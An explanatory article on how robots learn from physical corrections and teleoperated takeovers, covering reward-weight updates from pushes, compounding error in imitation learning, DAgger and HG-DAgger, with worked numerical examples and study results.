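# Correcting Robots by Pushing Them or Taking Control

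## What it means to correct a robot by acting on it

Correcting a robot by acting on it means moving its body or taking over its controls to change what it does, rather than telling it in words. For example, a worker might push a robot arm off its path, or an operator might use a joystick to take over a machine that is stuck. In an automated car under test, a safety driver takes the wheel when the car errs. Each of these acts is an *intervention*, something a person does in mid-task that changes what the robot is doing. People have always intervened to keep robots out of trouble, but more recently researchers have also used interventions to teach robots, so that they need less correction later.

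A robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table, but it holds the mug too high and has begun to tilt it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this scene in which a person worries that the mug will break if it falls from that height. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) adds the tilt that spills the coffee. A person sitting at the table can press the arm down with her hand while it continues its task, which is a *physical correction*. She can also take full control for a while by *teleoperation* (moving the robot from a distance with a joystick, a matching arm, a headset or a steering wheel), lower and level the mug, and then hand control back, which is a *takeover*. Or she can say "lower, and keep it upright".

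These give the robot different information. The press on the arm supplies a force and a direction at one moment, but the robot can't tell from it whether she means "lower" or "lower just here, because of the lamp". The takeover supplies a complete movement with exact heights and angles. But the mug probably also drifted a little to the left while she was steering, and the robot can't tell from one recording whether that mattered. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about recorded movements in general, and adds that language alone has the opposite problem, because it lacks the grounding in sensing and movement that control requires. "Lower, and keep it upright" names exactly the two properties that matter, but doesn't specify how much lower or how each joint should move.

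### Policies and the demonstrations behind them

Before anyone corrected it, the arm was following its *policy*, the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Policies are now usually neural networks. The mug arm's policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs a short sequence of movements. Robot researchers write a policy as π(A | o), the probability of a sequence of movements A given the current observation o.

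Most policies of this sort start from *demonstrations*, recordings of a person doing the task through the robot. Each recording pairs the robot's sensor readings at each instant with the action the person made it take. *Behavior cloning* trains the network to reproduce the person's action from the sensor readings. This is supervised learning, which is also used to train networks to label photographs, and it doesn't require scoring outcomes as good or bad.

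A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, also takes a sentence of instruction as input. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, which wrote out robot movements as if they were pieces of text. VLAs are appealing because knowledge from the web carries over, so an arm may pick out a kind of mug that no demonstrator handled. The training data have also grown. RT-1, a precursor of RT-2, learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes, while π0, a later VLA, used about 10,000 hours of teleoperated recordings. Developers have since added video of people at work.

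Correcting a VLA with a sentence currently works badly, even though VLAs take sentences as input. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* that sentences about how to carry out a task generally fail to raise the success of current VLAs, and often lower it.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Suppose the policy closes the gripper a centimeter off the right spot on the handle, so that the mug hangs at a slight angle. The demonstrators gripped the handle properly, so no recording shows a crooked mug or the movement that levels one. The network still outputs a movement, but it is now extrapolating, so this movement is more likely to be wrong than the last. A worse movement leads to a situation even less like the recordings. Roboticists call this process *compounding error*.

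Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, reports in its announcement of the vision-language-action model π*0.6 (2025) that with demonstrations alone it is fairly easy to get a robot that succeeds half the time and very hard to get one that succeeds every time. The company contrasts robots with models that produce a static output, where a small mistake does not change the next input in the same way.

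Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it compactly. Let the task take T steps, and let ε be the average chance per step that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. Let J stand for the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

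J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

One factor of T is there because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because one mistake can lead to errors at every step after it.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the policy's error rate is 1% per step. If mistakes did no lasting harm, the policy would get one step in a hundred wrong. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 wrong steps, which is the entire task. This is possible because ε is an average. A policy that always fumbles the grip at step one, but would copy the demonstrator perfectly at the other 99 steps, has an average error of exactly 1%. The fumble takes it off the demonstrator's path, so it never gets to carry out those 99 steps.

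Less contrived cases fall in between. If slips occur at random and the policy never recovers from one, 63% of runs contain a slip and the average run has about 37 wrong steps. In a sequence prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite, the formula gives about 29 wrong steps, because a second slip can cancel the first.

| After a slip | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The policy recovers at once | 1 |
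| A second slip can cancel the first | about 29 |
| The policy never recovers | about 37 |
| The policy never recovers, and always slips at step one | 100 |

The number of wrong steps cannot exceed the number of steps, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. For a 10-step task with a 1% error rate, the bound is a single wrong step, which hardly matters, but it grows with the square of the task's length until it reaches T.

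There is some dispute about how seriously to take the result that extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* contains a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can ask the demonstrator for advice during training. In that worst case, mistakes can't be repaired. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows more slowly when they can. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the run if a competent person takes over straight afterwards, and suppose the policy's error rate is ε in the situations that it gets *itself* into. Over T steps, the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to length. A tilted mug that takes five steps to level has a u of about 5, so with an error rate of 1%, the extra cost of the 100-step task is at most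 about 5. Spilled coffee can't be put back in the mug, so its u is much larger.

Interventions matter because of that condition on ε. Ordinary demonstrations don't include the situations that the policy's own errors create, but if a person takes over when the mug tilts, the recording starts from a tilted mug. HG-DAgger relies on such recordings. In this method, a person takes over when the policy errs, and engineers retrain the policy on what the person did.

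*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reports that *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that task length may do no harm when an agent chooses among separate options, such as words or chess moves, and is trained with a suitable objective. For robot movements, which vary continuously, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with length, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. Two common practices, committing to several movements at a time and drawing movements from a more complex probability distribution, reduce this problem, as do demonstrations that spread widely enough around the ideal path. If the physical system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the exponential growth.

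Some evidence also suggests that compounding error gets blamed for too much. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked why policies do better when they carry out a longer run of movements before looking at the cameras again. The usual explanation, that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound, accounted for part of the effect in their experiments, but the demonstrators' use of memory accounted for more. A person who pauses to let coffee settle keeps track of how long she has waited, which a policy that receives only the last frame or two cannot do. The experiments concern one design choice and relatively large sets of demonstrations, 200 or more per task, so they do not overturn the general picture. They do suggest that some failures in copying people come from information the recordings leave out, and a correction recorded through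 the same cameras will leave it out too.

### Corrections that end with the run and corrections that last

Robots that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring that holds it to its planned path. If a person pushes down on an arm carrying a mug, the arm yields, which keeps her safe, but it rises again when she lets go. As Bajcsy and colleagues observe, she has to keep pressing until the robot has finished, because the controller treats her push as a disturbance and the plan has not changed.

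Their alternative is to treat the push as evidence that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal. This requires a *reward function*, a formula that scores how good a robot's behavior is and that the robot then tries to maximize. Theirs is a weighted sum of features of the movement, such as the distance from mug to table and the angle of the cup, minus a penalty for the effort the person has to spend:

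r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is the list of features, θ is the list of their weights, u is the force the person applies, and λ sets how much her effort counts. The person has the right weights in mind, but the robot does not have them. When she presses the arm down, the robot raises the weight on staying close to the table and plans a new path, so the mug stays low after she lets go.

A *momentary* correction changes only the present run, whether its effect stops when the person lets go or when the mug reaches the table. A *lasting* correction changes what the robot does in later runs. Bajcsy and colleagues deliberately aimed to finish the current task properly, unlike earlier work that aimed to do better next time. Their updated weights become a lasting correction only if the robot keeps them for the next mug.

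It is not obvious that a robot should apply a correction to later tasks. Losey and colleagues note that people want different things, and that one person's wishes can change from task to task and from day to day. Someone who wants a full mug kept low, for example, may not care how high the robot carries an empty one.

The effects of takeovers and verbal corrections also don't last unless someone does further work. A takeover saves one mug, but if nobody trains on the recording, the same policy will tilt the next one in the same way. "Lower, and keep it upright" affects a VLA's movements, if at all, only while the words are part of its input. But someone can easily paste a sentence into the next instruction, which they can't do with a push.

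Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish between ways a robot's behavior can change. During a run, new observations can change the robot's next action without changing its network's parameters. Training changes the parameters and so changes later behavior, but the new version needs checking before release. The robot can also store a record or a skill in memory and use it again without changing the network.

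Training is still the usual way to make a lasting change to a robot's behavior. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes the company's work with firms whose problems ranged from an inside-out garment to an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. The remedy was much the same each time: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose which data to collect next.

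OopsieRecover is closer to the memory approach. A person takes over and adds a short description of the takeover's purpose. From these, the system writes a small program with a condition for when the correction applies (the mug is near its destination) and a penalty for violating it (tilting the mug). The VLA itself doesn't change. It proposes several movements, and the program picks the one with the lowest penalty. With five to eight corrections per task, Bahety and colleagues raised progress on real-world tasks to 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes. Because the method combines takeovers with descriptions, the gain is weak evidence for either one alone.

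A person can use interventions to steer how a robot behaves when she is not there only if the corrections last. Verbal instruction should already allow this in principle, because she can write down what she wants and the robot does it from then on. Corrections by action might do the same. One argument for them is that a takeover consists of movements paired with observations, the same form as the policy's own output, so it needs no translation.

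The answer may also change as robots improve. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), a learned policy stacks three cups into a pyramid in about 3.5 seconds, 4.2 times faster than an earlier accelerated policy, which took 14.71 seconds. A supervisor would have to notice an error, reach the arm and make a useful correction within that time. *Flash ALOHA* (2026) describes two-armed robots that learn to work at close to human speed.

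Physical Intelligence's engineers, who use takeovers in training, found that takeovers are limited by the person's skill at picking the right moment and then doing better than the robot. This is easy when the mug is about to tip over, but much harder when the robot already carries the mug well and its remaining faults are small ones the person would also make.

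## Learning what a person wants from a push on the robot's arm

Most robot arms that work beside people learn nothing from a push. Under impedance control, the spring-like scheme that brings the mug back up when the person lets go, the motors apply a correction at every instant:

correction = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and B is a damping term that keeps the arm from bouncing. If K is 200 newtons per meter at the robot's hand, holding the mug 10 cm below its planned path takes a steady push of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour, until the robot finishes. A softer spring makes the push easier, but the arm follows its plan less firmly.

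Losey and colleagues trace the scheme to work from 1985 and list other possible responses to contact. An arm can stop when it senses a push, go limp so that the person can move it freely, or slow down along the same path. These responses differ in how safe and comfortable the contact is, but none changes the robot's goal.

### Treating the push as evidence

Bajcsy and colleagues propose treating a push as evidence of what the person wants. To do this, the robot has to estimate the hidden weights θ in the person's reward function while it continues the task.

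This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which something important is hidden and the decision-maker gets only clues about it. Such problems have a best solution in principle, but computing it takes too long. Losey and colleagues cite a 2017 solver that could not exactly solve a toy problem within a second, even though the problem had only four state dimensions. A seven-joint arm has 14 state dimensions (a position and a velocity for each joint), plus one for each unknown weight.

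They therefore simplify the calculation. The robot plans as if its current estimate of the weights were correct, so it never acts just to find out what the person wants, and it never relies on her to move the arm. It also keeps a single best guess instead of a probability for every possible set of weights. In a small simulation, these shortcuts only slightly worsened the robot's performance. Its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible behavior, was 0.62 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.55 for a fuller calculation.

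The method then needs a model of how people push. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person is *noisily rational*: she can make any push, but she is more likely to make one that leads to a good result by her own weights. The probability grows exponentially with the value of the result,

P(push | θ) ∝ exp(value of the result under θ)

so a push whose result is worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. The robot can use this in reverse. If she presses down, weights that favor a low mug become more probable, because someone with those weights would be likely to press down.

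It would take too long to work out the value of each possible push for each possible set of weights, so the robot first converts the push into a whole path that the person might have wanted, the *intended trajectory*:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path, U is the push (zero at every moment except the one when she pushed), μ sets how far the path moves, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbors. The path changes shape like a stretched elastic band when someone presses on it. The two ends stay where they are, the point under her hand moves the most, and the points on either side move part of the way with it. Without A, the intended path would differ from the old path at only one point.

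The robot then adds up each feature along both paths. Let Φ(ξ) stand for these totals. It looks for weights that make the intended path score as far as possible above its own path, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights:

maximize θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The new weights equal the old weights plus a step size α times the difference in feature totals between the intended and planned paths. A feature's weight rises if the intended path has more of that feature and falls if it has less. The person's effort doesn't appear in the update because it doesn't depend on θ.

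Finally, the robot searches for the path with the highest score under the new weights and follows it with impedance control. Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the task instead of from the arm's current position. If the plan always began wherever the person was holding the arm, the arm would never resist her, so she couldn't feel whether its planned path still differed from the one she wanted.

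*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related system that would ideally run the whole cycle 60 times a second. The planner is slower, so after each push the robot ignores further pushes until it has a new path. The person feels the arm change course and stops pushing.

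### A push on the mug, with numbers

Suppose a robot carrying a mug scores each path by a weighted sum of three features: the mug's height above the table, the mug's tilt, and the path's length. Each feature is totaled along the path and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 0 for height, −0.5 for tilt, and a fixed −1 for length. The planned path has a height of 0.8, a tilt of 0.1, and a length of 0.2, so it scores 0 − 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.25. A lower path with the same tilt has a height of 0.4 and a length of 0.3, so it scores −0.35. The robot picks the path with the higher score, so it carries the mug high.

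The person presses the arm straight down, and the intended trajectory has a height of 0.5 and the same tilt as before. With a step size of 1, the weight on height becomes 0 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.3. The high path now scores −0.49 and the low path −0.47, so the robot switches to the low path and stays there after she lets go.

The change also carries over to parts of the task that she hasn't touched. For example, a robot that learns to keep low over one table will keep low over a second one. Losey and colleagues compared this method in simulation with one that bends the path in the direction of each push but learns no weights. The robot that learned weights replanned the whole remaining path and soon kept a cup of coffee away from a laptop by itself. The simulated person had to push the other robot more often and with more effort.

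Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, on a JACO2 arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot carried a cup to a goal but did one thing wrong: it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. The researchers chose the correct path themselves and showed it to participants beforehand, because they could not measure what each person privately preferred.

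With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time in contact, and the robot's path came closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated it higher on seven-point scales:

| Survey scale (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
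| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to predict | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in predictability was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly, which suggests that people could see that the robot had changed but could not tell what it had learned.

Learning was easier in this study because only one weight was unknown in each task, so the robot couldn't attribute a push to the wrong feature. That is a risk when several weights are unknown, because it's hard to change just one feature by pushing on a seven-joint arm.

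### When the push also tilts the mug

Suppose the person's hand slips slightly as she presses down, and the mug tips. The intended trajectory now has a height of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.3, compared with 0.8 and 0.1 on the planned path. The update rule above changes every weight at once, so Losey and colleagues call it *all-at-once* learning. The weight on height falls to −0.3 as before, but the weight on tilt goes from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The robot now penalizes a tilted mug less than it did before the push. If its weight on tilt had started at zero, it would have ended at +0.2, and the robot would have rewarded tilting the mug.

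This is *unintended learning*. To prevent it, Losey and colleagues propose assuming that the person means each push to change only one feature, and updating only the feature that changed the most. Height changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.2, so under this *one-at-a-time* rule the weight on height falls to −0.3 and the weight on tilt stays at −0.5. We can see the effect on the robot's behavior by adding a third path, which is low but leaves the mug tilted, and is shorter because the wrist turns less.

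| Path (height, tilt, length) | Score before the push | Score after, all at once | Score after, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, upright (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) | **−0.25** | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Low, upright (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | −0.35 | −0.45 | **−0.47** |
| Low, tilted (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | −0.40 | **−0.44** | −0.52 |

The robot takes the path with the highest score, shown in bold. After the all-at-once update, it carries the mug low and spills the coffee, but after the one-at-a-time update it does what she wanted.

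The one-at-a-time rule updates the right feature only if the push changes that feature the most. If her slip had changed the tilt by 0.35, the rule would have ignored the height and lowered the robot's penalty for tilting, a worse result than all-at-once learning would have given.

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules with simulated people. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well. When she tended to pull the arm toward herself by accident, she had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

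They then ran a study with twelve people, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds, on the same arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person did both tasks with both rules. The researchers told them which rule the robot was using but not how to push.

When both height and angle were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended with weights significantly closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it did better at keeping the cup's angle right but ended up further from the correct height. One plausible reason is that some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot learned nothing about height from them.

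In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule moved the weights in the wrong direction significantly less often, and participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and they didn't feel more successful at teaching the task. So the rule seems to reduce learning errors, but there is little evidence that it saves the person any work.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

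Both rules assume that the robot's list of features includes the one the person cares about. Suppose the list contains only the height of the mug, and she twists the robot's wrist to stop a spill. The twist will also raise or lower the mug a little, and the robot will learn a preference about height that she never meant to express. When Bobu and colleagues tried this case, the robot learned an unintended weight on height, and its path oscillated as the person kept correcting it.

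Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this problem. A robot that does so can say which combination of its features fits the push best, but the best fit may still be a bad one. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate how well *any* of the known features explains the push. They ask how efficient the push was: of all the pushes that would have changed the known features by the same amount, how much harder was this one than the gentlest? They express the answer as a confidence score,

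β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the known features, k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for a seven-joint arm), and λ is the price of effort.

Suppose λ = 1 and her push has a squared size of 25. If she presses down on a mug that is too high, the gentlest push that lowers it as much might have a squared size of 24, so β is 7/2 = 3.5. If she twists the wrist and the mug happens to drop a little, a push with a squared size of 4 might have lowered it just as much, so β is 7/42, or about 0.17. β is lower in the second case because most of her effort went into the twist, which the robot has no feature for.

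The robot converts β into a probability that one of its features explains the push, using example pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew. It then multiplies the size of the update by roughly this probability, so a push that its features explain badly changes almost nothing.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people who had never used the arm. The cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When the robot had the feature, the new method did about as well as the standard update (p = 0.9991 for the difference in regret). When the robot lacked it, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning.

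This keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wants. The person who twisted the wrist still has a tilted mug, and the robot now disregards her. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings the robot should stop and ask for clarification instead.

The check can also fail. In a related experiment with full demonstrations, participants moved a cup across a table while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, but it did have one for distance from a laptop. Some of the paths kept the cup away from both, and the robot inferred with high confidence that participants cared about the laptop. This problem should get worse as the list of features grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain something that fits any single push by coincidence. Bobu and colleagues suggest more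 varied input, since a wrong explanation that fits one correction is unlikely to fit many.

The check also can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who behaves differently from the model. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distances at every point on the path, so the ideal path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration of this kind looked like a poor attempt.

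### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when the robot can't explain a push using the features it already has, it asks the person to demonstrate the missing one with *feature traces*. For each trace, she moves the arm from where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, to where it no longer matters. She repeats this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

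Every point on a trace should score higher than every point after it. A trace with 39 points, the average in the experiments, therefore gives 741 comparisons, and ten traces give more than 7,000. A small neural network learns a score that falls along each trace, and this score becomes the new feature. The robot then goes back to the original push and updates the new feature's weight.

With an expert teaching a real JACO arm, this method produced more accurate reward functions than learning from the same number of full demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more data points. The researchers then asked twelve people with technical backgrounds to teach three features each. Because of the COVID pandemic, participants used a cursor to drag a simulated arm. The features they taught were much closer to an expert's than to random ones, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically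 significant (p = 0.0964).

It is less clear that this would work for someone correcting a robot in her own kitchen. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, but she would have to work out what had bothered her, and a feature like "comfort" is hard to demonstrate by moving the robot's arm. The networks also performed poorly when given both the positions and the orientation of the arm, because they picked up coincidental patterns. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer treatment, extends the idea beyond corrections by having a person teach the important features one by one before the robot learns how to combine them.

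Some of the ambiguity in a push seems to come from moving the arm, which changes several things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when a person drags an arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be her reason. They propose that she sometimes correct the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while she moves the objects in an extended-reality display, until she finds the movement acceptable. Because the robot's movement stays the same, the objects she moved must be the ones that mattered to her.

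The researchers tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could distinguish the two objects using traces made by moving the arm. When the traces came from moving the laptop, one model learned roughly the right feature. That model relied on measurements the researchers had designed by hand, such as the distance from the robot's hand to each object. Models that had to work out these relations learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all of the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop instead of the arm. Saying a few words while pushing the arm might be an easier way to show which object matters.

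### Pushes that only make sense together

Another hidden assumption is that each push can be interpreted separately. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries toward the wrong side of a table. The person wants them on the other side without squeezing or stretching the bag, but she can only push one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm in the right direction but distorts the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape.

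A robot that learns from each push separately will conclude from the first one that she doesn't care about the bag. It could wait until she has finished and learn only from the final path, but then it learns too late to use it during the task. The final path may also be a poor guide to what she wants, since the bag is in the wrong shape in some parts and the arms are in the wrong place in others.

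Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate set of weights. The score is the sum of how good the path was after each push, with later pushes counting more, minus the person's total effort. The robot compares this with the best score that someone with those weights could have achieved in the same number of pushes. If she didn't care about the bag, her second push was partly wasted effort and she could have done better without it, so those weights explain her behavior badly. Both pushes make sense if she wanted the bag intact.

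Finding the best sequence is slow because the search covers when to push as well as how. The researchers do this search in advance for a range of weights and store the answers, so only a quick calculation is needed while the person is pushing.

Nine people each corrected the two arms five times, and the robot had to pick the right weights out of three candidates:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence of pushes | 82% |
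| Final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so treating the pushes separately was no better than guessing. In a simpler simulation with fifteen people and a single robot, the final path alone did about as well as the whole sequence. The whole sequence had a clear advantage when there were two robots to coordinate. For one arm and one mug, then, the order of the pushes may not matter much. The test was also easy because the robot only had to choose among three possibilities, while real preferences aren't limited to a short list.

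### Robots that don't plan from a reward function

In all of these methods, the robot changes the weights it uses to score paths, and a planner then finds the path that scores best. A policy trained by behavior cloning has no such weights. If someone presses down on an arm that a VLA controls, the network receives slightly different camera images and joint angles and computes its next movement from them. Its parameters don't change, so it doesn't learn the person's preference.

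One way around this is to keep the reward function outside the network and use it to choose among the movements the network proposes, much as Bahety and colleagues do with penalty programs and recorded takeovers. The robot still needs the right features, so the difficulties above remain. Engineers can also do without a reward function by recording what the person did and training the network to copy it.

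## Taking control by teleoperation and retraining on the result

Most methods for retraining a policy on recorded takeovers derive from DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues proposed to address the compounding errors of behavior cloning.

### DAgger and its error bound

DAgger works in rounds. In each round, the current policy controls the robot for at least part of the time, while the demonstrator gives the action she would have taken at every step. Engineers add these pairs of observation and action to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole collection. During round i, the robot follows a mixture:

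π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

Here π* is the demonstrator, π̂_i is the current learned policy, and β_i is the probability that the robot carries out the demonstrator's action at each step. Usually β_i is 1 in the first round, which makes that round ordinary behavior cloning, and it shrinks in later rounds. In the simplest version, it is 0 in every later round.

If the policy grips the handle badly, the next dataset will contain crooked mugs, each paired with the movement that levels one. After enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

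J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + a constant

This is the earlier uTε bound, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if a competent person takes over immediately. The extra cost therefore grows with the task's length, not its square. The new term, ε_N, is the average error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over the situations from all N rounds.

The bound depends on several assumptions. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u grows with T and DAgger loses its advantage. A single policy must be able to copy the demonstrator well in all of these situations, or ε_N will stay large however many rounds there are. The demonstrator's share of control has to shrink quickly, and each round needs plenty of runs (with only a few, the number of rounds required grows with u²T²). Ross and colleagues also assume that the training error is strongly convex,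 shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, as it is for the simple linear policies in their experiments. The error of a neural network usually has many low points, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the networks that now control robots.

In the main test of DAgger with a human demonstrator, a policy steered a kart around a floating track in a racing game. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the demonstrator's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

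### Why DAgger suits human teachers badly

The demonstrator in DAgger often has to steer a robot that doesn't carry out her actions. When β is 0, it never does, so she can't see what effect they would have had. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people need this feedback to control a machine well.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this problem in using DAgger to teach a drone to avoid trees. The pilot's joystick did not move the drone, so the researchers drew a vertical line on his video feed that slid left or right with the joystick. He also reacted late because he had to respond to the drone's movements and could not anticipate them. If the drone suddenly turned toward a tree, the recording paired his correction with the wrong moment. The researchers also had to cut flights short when the drone got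 into danger, so they never collected some of the data that DAgger calls for.

When β is between 0 and 1, control switches back and forth between the person and the network. At β = 0.5 and ten steps a second, it switches about five times a second on average. Kelly and colleagues argue that people experience this as lag in the controls and change how they steer, often by overcorrecting. The network then learns to copy steering that the person would not produce in normal driving.

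She could instead label the recording afterwards, but she would have to estimate the right movement for every situation in it. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second run at 20 steps a second contains 600 situations. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) also reports that labeling a robot's own states is hard for people and prone to error. It suggests that ordinary demonstrations may work just as well when the policy is a deep network trained on enough data, which would remove much of the reason for using DAgger with human teachers.

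### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues give the person uninterrupted control whenever she wants it. Their method, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations and train a first policy by behavior cloning.
2. Run the policy while a person watches.
3. When she judges that the robot has entered an unsafe situation, she takes control, brings it back to a safe and stable one, and then hands control back.
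4. Record the observation and her action at every step while she is in control. At the moment she takes over, also record the policy's "doubt", a measure of its uncertainty.
5. After several runs, add the recordings to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.
7. Compute a doubt threshold from the values recorded at the takeovers.

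The policy in control during a round is

π_i(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

where π_H is the person, π_N is the learned policy (the "novice"), and g(x) is 1 when the person considers the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as DAgger's mixture, but the person's judgment replaces the coin toss. The person responds to x, the full situation, while the policy receives only o, what the sensors report. If she swerves because of something the sensors miss, the network has no way to learn when to swerve.

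Only steps with g(x) = 1 enter the data, so the policy never trains on its own actions. This keeps its mistakes out of the training set, but also discards its good actions.

Measuring doubt requires the policy to be an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree in situations like those in the training data and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Doubt is the length of the vector of their output variances. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, because the policy is closest to its final version by then.

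To check the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a simulated car in positions close to obstacles, some with doubt below the threshold and some above. Per kilometer, the car had about 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started above. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but they suggest that a car could use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

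### The driving experiment

In the main experiment, the policy had to steer a car between stationary cars on a two-lane road without hitting them or leaving the road. The stationary cars stood about 30 meters apart, in randomly chosen lanes. The policy received seven numbers, such as its own car's speed and the distance to the nearest stationary car in each lane, and output a steering angle and a speed.

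All three methods began with the same policy, which the researchers trained on 10,000 labeled steps of human driving. Each method then added about 2,000 labels per round for five rounds. HG-DAgger's last round was smaller because the policy no longer needed enough takeovers to produce that many labels.

For the on-vehicle test, the researchers used a real car on a real test area with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car, while a second driver, who could see the simulated obstacles, used a separate steering wheel and pedals. She took control by turning her wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The finished policies then drove through five obstacle layouts:

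| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

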